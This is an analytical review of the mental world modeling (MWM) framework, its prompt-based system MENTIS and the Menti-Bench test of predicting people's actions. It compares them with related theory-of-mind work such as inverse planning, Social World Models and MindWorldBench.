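A student leaves his office to get lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but he walks past it and looks behind a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted a Mexican truck, which isn't in the scene, and that he thought it was behind the building.

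Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model that reaches the same conclusion. It begins with a POMDP that predicts how somebody with given beliefs and desires would walk. Bayes' rule then runs the prediction backward, from the walk to the mind. For a single step, with *B*₀ and *B*₁ for the student's beliefs before and after he looks, *D* for his desires, *P* for what he sees, *S* for the situation and *A* for his action:

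P(*B*₀, *B*₁, *D*, *P*, *S* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) · P(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) · P(*P* | *S*) · P(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

The factors on the right-hand side of this Bayesian inverse planning formula cover, from left to right, how he acts on his beliefs and desires, how he updates his beliefs, what he can see, and what was plausible before he moved.

The kitchen scene is a smaller example, again with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the woman saw the mug being moved. She goes to the cabinet 95 percent of the time if she saw it and 5 percent of the time if she didn't. If she goes to the cabinet, the probability that she saw the move rises to 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 89 percent.

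Sixteen people rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 animated scenes. Across the scenes, the model's estimates correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version of the model in which the student always knows where the trucks are reached 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A simple formula that used only the direction of movement reached 0.62 for desires, but at 0.77 it did about as well as the full model on beliefs, which weakens the evidence for modeling beliefs separately. The evidence is clearer in a second experiment, in which participants had to work out from a walker's path where three hidden food carts stood. The full model correlated with their answers at 0.91 and the movement formula at 0.61.

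The walkers were shapes on a screen, so these correlations measure agreement with human observers, not access to anybody's real thoughts.

Like MWM, inverse planning takes the viewpoint of an outside observer. The student's beliefs change as he sees more, but Baker and colleagues hold his desires constant within an episode, so a rude cook can't change his preference for Lebanese food. The larger difference is that inverse planning infers a mental state from behavior, while MWM starts with the mental state and predicts behavior and its consequences. MWM's three functions, for observation, action and transition, don't specify how the simulator should arrive at that mental state. The distribution *Q* covers the target's guesses about other people, but it specifies only what those guesses depend on. To use MWM on a real person, a robot would first need something like inverse planning.

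### The closest recent work

*Embodied AI Agents* (June 2025), by Pascale Fung and colleagues at Meta, used the term "mental world model" a year before MWM. It proposes that assistants keep a written description of each user's mind, including attention, short-term and long-term memory, short-term intentions, long-term goals, emotions, beliefs about the physical world and beliefs about other people's minds. Much of this reappears in MWM's nine fields, although MWM adds norms and obligations and has no separate field for memory. Fung and colleagues also want assistants to predict how a user will react emotionally to a message, but they don't give a transition model for this, and they treat the physical world model in a separate section.

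*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review dated 17 December 2025, goes much further and already uses the abbreviation MWM. In its model, the state combines physical and psychological attributes. Agents observe both their surroundings and their own minds, and they can perform cognitive actions such as recalling a memory. A transition function predicts an agent's next state from its current state and all agents' actions. Someone who has read only the abstract of Fei and Zhao's paper might think most of these ideas were new there.

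One difference in the mathematics favors MWM. Liu and colleagues write the probability of an agent's action as P(*A* | *E*, *M*, *O*), where *M* is memory, *O* is observations and *E* is the physical state of the environment. If *E* includes the mug in the cabinet, the formula allows the woman to walk to the cabinet based on information she doesn't have. MWM's formula rules this out because it depends only on the target observation. Liu and colleagues' explanation mentions only memory and observations, so *E* may have been included by mistake. Their review mainly compares 19 theory-of-mind methods and 26 benchmarks, and presents no system or experiment of its own. Fei and Zhao cover neither this review nor the Meta paper in their discussion of related work.

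*Mental World Modeling* covers its nearest precursor, *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in September 2025), which describes a social world with two probabilities. The first is the probability that the other people will take particular actions in the present state. The second is the probability of the next state given the present one, the agent's action and the others' actions. Mental world modeling (MWM) multiplies the same two probabilities and sums the products when it averages over other people's actions.

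Zhou and colleagues designed a format called S³AP, in which a language model rewrites a story as a series of steps, each recording the state of the environment and each person's observations, mental states and actions. In their example, a mother named Mia has forbidden video games, comes to clean a messy hall and finds her daughter Isla playing there. The model records the hall as the state, notes that Isla can see all of it, and lists Mia's disappointment as a mental state and her leaving as an action. It does this without being given the question, which a second model then answers using both the story and the parsed version.

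The gains were largest on FANToM, a test built on conversations that people leave and rejoin, missing what others say in between. A model gets credit for a piece of conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. OpenAI's o1 improved from 41.5 to 62.3 percent. The average across the five models compared rose from about 32 to 45 percent when calculated from their individual results, though the paper's text gives 39 and 50.

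Part of that improvement may have come from the parser rather than the format. OpenAI's o3 wrote the parsed versions, so o1 had help from a second model that the baseline lacked. A separate experiment on ParaToMi, a set of reworded false-belief stories, makes this less worrying. Parsed versions from the smaller o3-mini raised o1's score from 84 to 94 percent, although o3-mini scored only 82 percent on its own. The format did little for small models. On ParaToMi, a Qwen3 model with 7 billion parameters gained one point, while one with 80 billion gained 14.

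Zhou and colleagues also looked at 64 of o1's remaining mistakes and traced nearly 80 percent of them to the parsing. In one story, Evelyn moves a persimmon from a basket to a bucket after Amelia has left the garden. The parser recorded Amelia as seeing everything, so the answer was "bucket" instead of "basket".

Foresee and Act adds a simulation step to live interaction. An agent proposes an action, a language model predicts the social state that would follow, and the agent revises its action based on the prediction. On the hard scenarios of SOTOPIA, where two characters pursue private goals in conversation, this raised goal scores by up to 18 percent. It helped more when the characters' goals conflicted than when they cooperated. Some pairings of agent and simulator did worse, such as Llama 4 Maverick with o1 as its simulator, apparently because the agent couldn't make good use of the simulator's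 predictions.

### What is new in MWM

| Model | What the state contains | Viewpoint | Can actions change minds? | What it simulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agents | the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions | the agent's own | its own beliefs, through its senses | usually nothing |
| Interactive POMDPs | physical state and nested models of others | one participant | yes, through what others observe | future moves, to find the best plan |
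| Inverse planning | the situation and one person's beliefs and desires | outside observer | beliefs only | the person's planning, to explain a movement |
| *Embodied AI Agents* | written descriptions of users' minds | an assistant | yes, as something to predict | nothing specified |
| Liu and colleagues | environment, memories and observations | one agent or the whole group | yes | the next state, in theory only |
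| Zhou and colleagues | environment, observations, mental states and actions | outside reader or one participant | yes | the next state after one proposed action |
| MWM | detailed physical and mental states | outside simulator, with a view for the target | yes | the next state after every candidate action |

Fei and Zhao overstate the conceptual difference between MWM and Social World Models. They say MWM goes further because it renders a first-person view from a third-person state and explicitly simulates physical and mental transitions. But Zhou and colleagues also give each person an observation, define a function that produces it, and simulate a next state. Interactive POMDPs have had observation functions and changing beliefs for two decades. Taken individually, the MWM features in the table had all been proposed before.

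The combination seems to be new, at least compared with these precursors. The S³AP parser extracts both the state and the observations directly from the story, whereas MWM derives observations from the joint state in a separate step. If a system wrongly predicts that Amelia will go to the bucket, a researcher can therefore check whether it misrepresented the garden or represented it correctly but overestimated how much of it she could see. MWM also simulates a future for every option before choosing one, whereas Foresee and Act considers a single action and revises it.

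The most useful addition, though the least theoretical, is probably Menti-Bench's gold annotations for the intermediate stages as well as the final answer. With these, Fei and Zhao can replace one stage at a time and measure how much error it caused. Zhou and colleagues had a smaller set, 100 hand-made parses of ParaToMi stories, but used it to grade parsers rather than to test a whole chain of predictions. MWM is therefore better described as a careful combination of known parts, with a way to test each one, than as a new theory of other minds.

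### Later work on the same idea

Besides SocialDreamer, which cites MWM, two papers from later in 2026 take up the same idea without citing Fei and Zhao.

One of them is *Beyond Large Language Models*, by Qingshi Wang and Huiqi Tong, who call their framework the Mental World Model. They cite both the review by Liu and colleagues and Social World Models. Their system has no separate physical state. It takes a series of events described in words and constructs up to three "subjective worlds", each a different way the person might interpret what happened. If a friend doesn't reply to a message, the friend might be busy in one world and offended in another. The system scores 40 mental factors and predicts behavior in each world, then averages the predictions, weighted by how likely each interpretation is. MWM instead uses one interpretation of the scene and considers several possible actions.

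Wang and Tong also model how past events lose their influence on a person's present state. Each event has an importance between 0 and 1, and more important events fade more slowly, over periods ranging from 3 to 60 days. After a month, an event of importance 1 keeps about 61 percent of its original weight, and one of importance 0.1 keeps about 3 percent. MWM has no such rule, so anything Alice still feels about last month must already be part of her current mental state.

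On DynToM, a test of how mental states change over a story, the system answered 96.48 percent of 1,420 questions correctly, against 84.35 percent for the best plain language model, Gemini-3.8-Flash. On RecToM, which uses conversations about recommendations, the figures were 94.00 and 89.50 percent. Removing the components that represent how the person sees themselves and the things around them cut accuracy on the paper's own event sequences from 95.0 to 62.0 percent. These results strongly support representing a mind in detail, but they don't test the joint state, because the tasks include no physical scene to combine with the mental state.

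*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fills a gap in Fei and Zhao's argument by testing eleven video models, where they tested none. Each of the 744 cases gives a model a picture and a sentence about what a character perceives, believes or wants, with no mention of any action. For example, if the sentence is "The man thinks his keys are in the red box," the video should show him opening it, even if the picture shows the keys somewhere else. The cases come in pairs that share a picture but differ in the character's mental state.

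The videos looked good, with average quality between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5. The characters much less often did what their mental state implied:

| Video model | Behavior matches the mental state (%) | Scene stays consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Kling V3 | 47.2 | 66.3 |
| Wan 2.6 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 28.7 | 54.0 |
| CogVideoX | 27.7 | 54.2 |
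| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 23.0 | 68.3 |
| LongCat-Video | 22.2 | 65.1 |
| Runway Gen-4 | 18.6 | 49.4 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| LTX 2.3 | 11.9 | 58.7 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the videos and, in a sample of 100, agreed with a panel of ten people on whether the behavior was right in 92 percent of them. The results for pairs are less reliable. Li and colleagues report that Kling got both videos right in 50.0 percent of pairs, which can't be true of the full set if only 47.2 percent of Kling's videos were right.

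Li and colleagues attribute many failures to an "Omniscient Bias", meaning that characters act on what is true instead of what they believe. The object-only program makes the same error in the mug example. This bias should lower scores mainly on prompts about beliefs and very little on prompts about desires, but Veo 3.1, the best model, scored nearly as low on desires (61.6 percent) as on beliefs (58.3 percent). For that model, at least, the problem seems to be more general. A low score can also mean that the character did nothing relevant.

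The test supports Fei and Zhao's diagnosis of video models, even though it is easier in one way: the prompt gives the models the mental state that MENTIS would have to infer. It doesn't test the remedy, because none of the comparisons adds an explicit mental state to a video model to see whether the man then opens the right box. The eleven models tested also don't include Sora or Genie, the video models that Fei and Zhao used as their examples.

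## How MENTIS chooses an answer, step by step

MENTIS takes a scene, a target, a question and six possible actions, and returns the letter of the action it chooses. It first builds a branch for each option, consisting of the action and the future it would lead to, and then chooses among the finished branches. A language model that answers directly picks a letter without building these branches.

The paper's worked example is a scene from Menti-Bench. Amy is painting watercolors at her dorm desk, and a sticky note on her drawing board is a reminder to finish the campus trees tonight. Lisa invites her to play sports, and Amy agrees to come for a bit. Earlier that week, Amy had touched Lisa's sports bag to clear a chair, and Lisa had told her to ask before moving her gear. After the games, Lisa gets back first and drops the bag on the chair in front of Amy's desk, where it hides the drawing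 board. She says she thought Amy was done painting for today. Amy comes in with a bottle and a towel in her hands.

The question is "What should Amy do next?" In option A, the correct one, Amy puts her things down, says that the painting still needs attention and asks Lisa to move the bag. In option D, the closest wrong answer, Amy moves the bag herself while Lisa stands nearby. Fei and Zhao publish the dataset's annotation of this scene but not a recorded run of MENTIS on it, so the steps below describe what each stage would have to produce for MENTIS to choose option A.

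| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State parsing | story, images or video | the joint state |
| 2. Observation generation | the joint state | what the target can perceive, know and infer |
| 3. Action decomposition | the six options | a physical carrier and a meaning for each |
| 4. Branch simulation | the joint state and one action | the next physical and mental states, for each option |
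| 5. Scoring | the finished branches | three grades, a rank and possibly a veto for each |
| 6. Decision | the grades and ranks | one letter |

### Writing down the scene

In the first stage, a language model fills in the framework's joint state using a fixed form in JSON, a text format that stores data as labeled fields. For Amy's scene, the physical half has to record the bag on the chair, the hidden drawing board and Amy's full hands. The mental half has to record Amy's belief that the unfinished painting is on the desk and Lisa's mistaken belief that Amy is done with it. It also has to include Amy's wish to finish tonight, her wish to correct Lisa without blaming her, and Lisa's rule about her gear, which is from earlier in the week but still applies.

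Fei and Zhao chose JSON because software can easily check it, log it and compare it with the annotations. The syntax probably doesn't improve the answers. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same kind of information about 100 false-belief stories as JSON and as a bullet list. It answered 88 percent correctly with JSON, 89 percent with the list and 85 percent without the information.

Some records present the story as one to five images with a short text. For these, the prompt tells the model to quote any caption boxes word for word, work out the order of events and note who can see what. Video takes more preparation because the models accept still frames, not continuous footage. The software selects frames at scene changes, adds others at regular intervals to cover quiet stretches, merges near-duplicates and limits the total. Each frame has a timestamp. A speech-recognition model transcribes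 the soundtrack, and the parser assigns lines to speakers where the frames show who is talking. If transcription fails, MENTIS records the failure and continues.

Fei and Zhao write that ambient sound enters the state along with the dialogue. That seems optimistic, since a transcript is mostly words and could easily omit a slammed door or a tone of voice. Lisa's remark about the painting might be an apology or a dig, depending on her tone.

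### What Amy knows

The second stage turns the joint state into Amy's observation. It lists what she can see and hear, her own beliefs, goals and emotions, and her guesses about other people's minds. Where she has no access to a fact, the generator should write "Unknown". In this scene it has to leave the exact position of the drawing board open, because the bag is in the way. It should include Lisa's remark, which tells Amy what Lisa believes. (The published summary of the story puts the remark before Amy's entrance, so she presumably hears it from the door.)

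Filtering a story before answering is an older idea. *Think Twice* (2023), by Alex Wilf and colleagues, introduced SimToM, a pair of prompts. The first cuts the story down to the events a character knows about, and the second asks the question using only what remains. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), SimToM does this because models often reason from their own all-knowing view instead of the character's.

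Filtering introduces its own errors. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) checked how GPT-3.5-Turbo handled 50 false-belief questions with SimToM. In 18 percent of them, the model treated something the character didn't know as known, and in 30 percent it treated something the character knew as unknown. When Jeon and Lee instead left the story whole and asked the model to explain in prose what the character did and didn't know, the error rates fell to 2 and 6 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and the ones Fei and Zhao used presumably filter better. But the prose method also helped the stronger GPT-4o, raising its score from 79.6 to 91.5 percent on the false-belief questions of FANToM, the test with conversations that people leave and rejoin. Fei and Zhao define a rate for how often MENTIS leaks information a character doesn't have, but they don't report its value.

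MENTIS combines features of the two methods. It states what a character doesn't know, as Jeon and Lee's prompt does, but in a strict format, as many filtering methods do. Jeon and Lee suspect that strict formats make models reason worse. A field marked "unknown" is also less informative than a sentence saying that Amy can't see where the board is. The comparison of JSON with bullet lists doesn't show whether free prose would work better, because both are layouts for the same structured fields.

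A bigger gap between the framework and MENTIS appears in the fifth stage. In the framework, the target chooses an action from her observation alone, but the evaluator in MENTIS receives both the observation and the complete current state. That state includes facts that the second stage withheld, so MENTIS depends on the language model to disregard them.

### Six options and six futures

The third stage splits each option into a carrier and a meaning, and lists the objects the option affects. For option A, the carrier is Amy putting down the bottle and towel and speaking, and the meaning is a request that also corrects Lisa's mistake. For option D, the carrier is Amy lifting the bag off the chair, and the meaning is that she is clearing her workspace without asking.

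Fei and Zhao call the module that performs this stage a "pseudo-agent" because it stands in for the target but doesn't invent any actions. They used the same unnamed model in this role in every comparison, whichever model did the simulating. A weak world model may therefore have worked from action descriptions that a stronger model wrote.

In the fourth stage, MENTIS predicts what each option would lead to. One module predicts the physical scene after the action, another predicts everyone's state of mind, and a merging step joins the two. Under option A, Lisa clears the chair, Amy can get to her painting, and Lisa no longer thinks she is done. Amy is relieved and returns to her work. Under option D, the chair is just as clear, but Amy has broken Lisa's rule and damaged their relationship. Both facts belong to the mental half of the prediction. A program that tracks only objects would have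 no basis for choosing A over D, and it might well choose D because that option doesn't depend on Lisa's cooperation.

Both modules start from the scene before the action, and neither receives the other's prediction, so Fei and Zhao's example has the same problem as Bob's keys. Whether the bag moves depends on how Lisa takes the request, and Amy's relief depends on the bag being moved. The physical module could predict that Lisa picks up the bag while the mental module predicts that she refuses. Fei and Zhao say that the merging step combines the two predictions, but they don't describe a check for contradictions. The evaluator might catch a contradiction later.

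### Grading the branches

The evaluator receives the question and, for each branch, the current state, the target observation, the action and the simulated future. It gives every branch three grades between 0 and 1:

- **Mental consistency:** would the target choose this action given her beliefs and goals, and do the simulated changes in people's minds follow from it?
- **Physical plausibility:** could the simulated outcome happen?
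- **Social appropriateness:** does the action fit the people's relationships, manners, customs, moral limits and duties?

It also ranks the branches against each other, without ties. If it classifies an action as unsafe or illegal, it can veto the branch, which sets the branch's value to zero regardless of its grades. Otherwise, the value is a weighted combination of the three grades.

Fei and Zhao don't give the weights, but their overview figure shows grades for another scene, in which Alice wants to delay Bob from finding a folder without his noticing. In one option, she rips something up and throws it in the trash. This gets 0.8 for mental consistency, 0.7 for physical plausibility and 0.2 for social appropriateness. In another, she puts on an act and sends Bob to look elsewhere, which gets 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Assuming equal weights, the first option scores (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.57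 and the second (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.87, so MENTIS chooses the second. The two options tie on mental consistency, and most of the difference comes from social appropriateness.

This is an odd way to predict what people will do, since people are sometimes rude or break the law. If a story makes clear that a character is about to shoplift, a veto gives the correct branch a value of zero, so that branch can win only if every other branch is also at zero. The social grade also counts against such a branch, though less strongly. Neither is a problem in Amy's scene, where the question is what she should do and the considerate option is correct.

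MENTIS grades all the branches in one prompt. If it can't read the resulting grades, it grades the branches one at a time. Fei and Zhao chose joint grading after comparing it with separate grading on 30 records; their rule was to prefer the method that produced fewer ties. They also set the models' reasoning effort to medium, because their rule was to use the lowest level that was not measurably worse. They write that they excluded these 30 records from every reported result, but this seems inconsistent with result tables that cover all 448.

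Ordinary code makes the decision by choosing the branch with the highest value. When the top branches are within a small tolerance of each other, the code compares their ranks, then their separate grades. If that doesn't settle it, the code makes an arbitrary choice that is the same on every run. Fei and Zhao don't say how large the tolerance is or which of the three grades the code compares first.

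A ranking without shared places always separates two branches, so the later tie-breaks should matter only when there is no ranking, as could happen when branches are graded one at a time. In a close case, the language model's own ranking therefore determines the answer, even though the rule that uses it is outside the model. The rule always produces the same letter from the same grades and ranks, but the same scene may get different grades on different runs.

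### How one error changes the answer

The table below applies this to Amy's scene. All the grades are invented, and the values are calculated with equal weights. The option of reaching behind the bag is also invented, because Fei and Zhao describe only options A and D.

| Branch | Mental | Physical | Social | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ask Lisa to move the bag | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| D: move the bag herself | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
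| D, if the state omits Lisa's rule | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Reach behind the bag for the board | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| The same, if the board's position leaks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

When every stage works, A wins easily. D has a better physical grade because Amy can lift a bag without anyone's consent, but its other two grades are poor.

The first stage could easily miss Lisa's rule, because the rule comes from an earlier incident and the bag now has a different effect, hiding a painting. If it does, D looks like an ordinary way to clear a chair. D's social grade rises, and its mental grade also rises because Amy no longer has a reason to hold back. D then ties with A at 0.90, and the answer depends on how the evaluator happens to rank them. Fei and Zhao also say that this omission makes D indistinguishable from A.

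MENTIS is unlikely to recover from such an omission, because the later stages, as Fei and Zhao describe them, work from the parsed state and don't receive the story again. Zhou and colleagues give their answering model both the story and the parsed version, so it can still use a rule that the parser missed, but it can also use facts that the character doesn't know.

A leaked fact raises the score of a different option. Amy can't see where the board is, so reaching behind the bag for it would be strange. If the observation wrongly includes the board's position, reaching for it looks like the easiest solution, since it bothers nobody and leaves Lisa's things alone. That option then scores 0.93, beating A's 0.90. Fei and Zhao write that several wrong options in the real record become more attractive after this leak, but they don't say which.

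The evaluator can also choose D after a perfect simulation if it gives too much importance to what is physically easy. Bad weights alone are unlikely to cause this. With these grades, physical plausibility would need more than 83 percent of the total weight for D to win, assuming the other two criteria split the rest equally. It seems more likely that the evaluator would grade the whole branch too highly because the chair is clear. Grades of 0.9 for mental consistency and social appropriateness would raise D's score to 0.93, even with the broken rule stated in the model's input.

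Fei and Zhao sort the failures of MENTIS into seven types. The table uses their examples for the missing rule, the leaked position and the evaluator; the other examples are invented.

| Error type | What it could look like in Amy's scene |
|---|---|
| State omission | the state leaves out Lisa's rule about her gear |
| State hallucination | the state describes Amy as furious, which nothing in the story supports |
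| Perspective leakage | Amy's observation includes the exact position of the board |
| Action misparse | the parser takes Amy's polite request for an accusation |
| Physical transition error | Lisa picks up the bag, but the board is still out of view |
| Mental transition error | Amy explains that she isn't finished, and Lisa still thinks she is |
| Evaluator error | D gets the best value although the simulation shows the harm it does |

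The main practical reason for having so many stages is to tell these mistakes apart. When a model answers directly and gives the wrong letter, a researcher can't tell from the letter alone which mistake caused it. MENTIS saves the output of every stage, so a researcher can look for the place where Lisa's rule disappeared. However, the saved text may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

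### How many model calls one answer takes

MENTIS logs the tokens, the small units of text that models process, for each call, but Fei and Zhao don't report how many calls a record needs. Their description of the stages suggests at least 16 for a record with six options: one for the state, one for the observation, one to split the options into carriers and meanings, twelve to simulate a physical and a mental future for each option, and one to grade them. If MENTIS splits each option in a separate call, the total is 21. Both totals assume that ordinary code does the merging. Repairing broken JSON or grading the branches separately would add calls.

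So 16 to 21 calls is a reasonable guess, compared with one for a direct answer and six for self-consistency, which samples six chains of reasoning and takes the majority answer. The waiting time doesn't have to grow in proportion, because the six branches run in parallel, and neither does the cost, because some calls are much longer than others. Extra calls don't guarantee a better answer. On false-belief stories with GPT-4o, Zhou and colleagues' method, which parses the story once and then answers, beat two specialized methods that made more calls.

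### Limits that Fei and Zhao acknowledge

Fei and Zhao present MENTIS as a baseline and list several weaknesses of building it from prompts. Its results depend on how the prompts are worded. A small change can alter one stage while the system keeps the same name, so every run records which version of each prompt it used. The language models sometimes return output in the wrong form or infer more about a person's mind than the scene supports. Mistakes also pass from one stage to the next.

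Fei and Zhao treat the mental states as hypotheses, which a person can revise by editing the file. MENTIS has no step for revising them itself. If the simulated future makes no sense given what Amy can see, MENTIS does not send the scene back to the parser. Fei and Zhao propose such checks for later systems.

Another limit is that MENTIS only chooses from supplied options. The dataset gives it six actions, one of which is correct, whereas a robot in Amy's room would have to generate the option of asking Lisa. Fei and Zhao say that the pseudo-agent could in principle propose its own actions from the target's observation, but they didn't test this. They deliberately separated proposing actions from choosing among them, so that a low score couldn't result from a failure to propose good actions.

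MENTIS also stops after one step. It can predict that Lisa will be annoyed about the bag, but it doesn't carry the annoyance over to the next morning, when Amy wants to borrow something. *Beyond Large Language Models* describes a system that keeps updating one person's mental state as events accumulate. Zhou and colleagues also looked only one step ahead, partly to save resources and partly because errors build up. If each simulated step had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all five steps in a sequence would be right only 59 percent of the time. Fei and Zhao expect longer simulations to need memory, a way to carry uncertainty forward, and transition models that learn from data.

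## The Menti-Bench test and what its right answers mean

Amy's scene is one of the 448 in Menti-Bench. Of these, 320 are text stories averaging 286 words, 100 use pictures, and 28 are video clips with sound. Every scene stops when the target is about to act.

The gold annotations cover the joint state, the target observation and the state that would follow each of the six actions, which makes 448 × 6 = 2,688 annotated futures. MENTIS receives none of these annotations in a normal run.

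| Scene type | Scenes | Share | What the decision tends to depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 213 | 47.5% | beliefs, intentions, emotions, politeness |
| Object or resource | 126 | 28.1% | ownership, access, what an object can be used for |
| Spatial or perceptual | 58 | 12.9% | who can see or reach what |
| Risk or norm | 51 | 11.4% | safety, consent, privacy, obligations |

About 78 percent of the scenes have two to four characters. In the rest, the target is alone, so there is no other mind to infer, though the target can still be wrong about where something is. Slightly more than half of the scenes take place at home.

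Fei and Zhao adapted existing material on theory of mind and social reasoning to their format. The language models may have seen some of the originals in training. Rewriting the stories makes that less of an advantage, but Fei and Zhao don't report checking for this exposure.

### Controls against shortcuts

A system can do well on a multiple-choice test without understanding the stories if the correct options have something in common, such as their letter or length. In Menti-Bench, each letter is correct between 71 and 79 times, so a system that always answers E, the most common correct letter, gets 79 of 448 scenes right, or 17.6 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing. Correct options are slightly longer than wrong ones, averaging 28.4 words against 26.6, so a preference for long options might help a little.

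For the text stories, Fei and Zhao also revised the options in two rounds so that the correct one wouldn't stand out, and tested whether a separate language model could guess the answer from the options alone. They rewrote the stories to show what people do instead of explaining it. A story in this style might have a character slam a drawer and leave the reader to work out that she is angry.

Without the story, the eight models still average 31.3 on the finished dataset, nearly twice the chance rate, so some clues remain. According to the paper, this is because some wrong options make little sense as anybody's next action.

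Pictures and videos needed other checks, because a generated image can easily omit a detail the scene depends on. The researchers reviewed each picture story before generating the images, ran three checks on the results, and corrected or regenerated the faulty ones. A picture can't show that the person in the blue jacket is called Lisa, so where an option uses a name, the accompanying text identifies the people by name. Of 50 finished videos, human reviewers kept the 28 whose picture and sound matched the annotated scene. The filter was sensible, but with so few videos left, each one accounts for 3.6 percentage points of the video score.

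### How final-action F1 works

Final-action F1 is the average of six scores, one for each letter. Each score combines precision (how often the system is right when it picks the letter) with recall (how many of the scenes with that correct letter it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has twelve scenes, two for each of the six letters, and a system's only mistake is to answer A where B is correct. It answers A three times and is right twice, so A has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. B has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. The other four letters have an F1 of 1. The average F1 is (0.80 + 0.67 + 4) / 6 = 0.91, almost the same as the accuracy of 11/12, or 0.92.

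The two measures differ more when a system favors one letter. Always answering E on Menti-Bench gives an accuracy of 17.6 percent but a final-action F1 of 5.0, because the other five letters score zero. Neither measure depends on how confident the system was, so a narrow preference for the right option scores the same as near certainty.

### Likely, advisable and defensible actions

Fei and Zhao describe the correct answer in three different ways. In the task instructions, it is the target's "most likely next action". In the two scenes the paper shows in detail, Amy's and the one in which Alice wants to delay Bob, it is what the character "should" do next. In the dataset's documentation, it is the "uniquely defensible best action".

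Often all of these lead to the same answer choice, because good advice also predicts what people will do when they act reasonably. The woman who left her mug on the table will probably look for it there, and given what she knows, the table is also the sensible place to look.

This stops working when somebody predictably does the wrong thing. Suppose Dan has been waiting at a clinic for an hour and has already snapped at the receptionist twice. She now calls in a patient who arrived after him. In one option he shouts at her, and in another he calmly asks whether there has been a mistake. Everything in the story suggests that he will shout. He should ask, and most people would defend only that choice. If the annotators chose the defensible action, a system that correctly predicts Dan will shout is marked wrong.

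Fei and Zhao acknowledge such cases, noting that a character's anger can explain an action that still violates a duty or a moral constraint. They also designed the options to differ in, among other things, whether they comply with norms. Many tired roommates in Amy's position would move the bag without asking.

"Should" is also ambiguous. In the other scene, MENTIS picks the option in which Alice deceives Bob. That would be strange moral advice, so "should" presumably means "what would serve her goal". In the mug scene, a bystander who saw the mug being moved could reasonably say that the woman should go to the cabinet. A system might understand everyone in the scene and still choose the wrong option because it misread "should".

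A more charitable reading is that "best action" means the action the story best supports, which would make the gold answer a prediction. But Fei and Zhao don't report how many of the 448 questions contain "should", and they have no separate label for what the target would probably do.

The distinction matters here because language models seem to lean toward good behavior. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, point out that the usual training of AI assistants rewards answers that people consider helpful, normative or socially desirable. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that turning a raw text predictor into an assistant makes its behavior less like that of people. An assistant with this bias would do well on a test of what Dan ought to do but badly on a test of what he will do. If most gold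 answers in Menti-Bench are also the considerate ones, the score can't distinguish a model that predicts behavior well from one that just picks the considerate option. An easy way to check would be to have a model pick the most considerate option in each story, ignoring what the target believes and wants, and see how often it matches the gold answer.

A single gold letter also doesn't show how much people's actions would vary. Suppose that out of 100 people in Amy's position, 60 would ask Lisa to move the bag, 30 would move it themselves and 10 would do something else. Asking is the most likely action, but a system would be wrong about 40 people if it always predicted that. A robot that has to plan around Amy would benefit from knowing there is a 30 percent chance that she will move the bag herself.

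Nobody has observed these 100 people. Fei and Zhao acknowledge that the gold answers reflect what they and the annotators found defensible, and that the norms aren't universal. For example, two sisters who share a room might see nothing wrong with moving a bag.

### The human score of 98.5

People who answered the same questions about the same scenes scored 98.5. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, who they were or how often they agreed with one another. It also doesn't say whether 98.5 is their average score or the result of a vote, and the two could differ a lot. If each person independently chose the gold answer 80 percent of the time, a majority of nine people would choose it 98 percent of the time.

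The researchers had also reviewed ambiguous text stories by hand and changed some of the gold answers, which will have raised the score too. As an invented example, suppose people choose the gold answer in 99 percent of 400 clear scenes but in only 60 percent of 48 ambiguous ones. Their overall score is about 95 percent. If better labels raise the 60 percent to 95, the overall score rises to 98.6 percent without anyone getting better at predicting other people.

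Editing scenes to remove ambiguity is good practice for a diagnostic test, because an error on an ambiguous scene is weak evidence about the system that made it. Fei and Zhao conclude from the human score that the task is "nearly unambiguous". That seems fair for these edited scenes, but real situations can be ambiguous.

According to the paper, Menti-Bench is suitable for comparing two systems on the same scenes, finding the stage at which a system goes wrong, and checking whether a system needs the story at all, but it isn't meant for ranking models. The paper treats the picture and video results as showing only a direction. The best model leads the next two by 0.6 points, or about three scenes, which supports this caution.

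### Centaur and the prediction of recorded choices

Another line of research starts with choices that people actually made. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcript collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. In one kind of task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Centaur reads the instructions and everything that has happened so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

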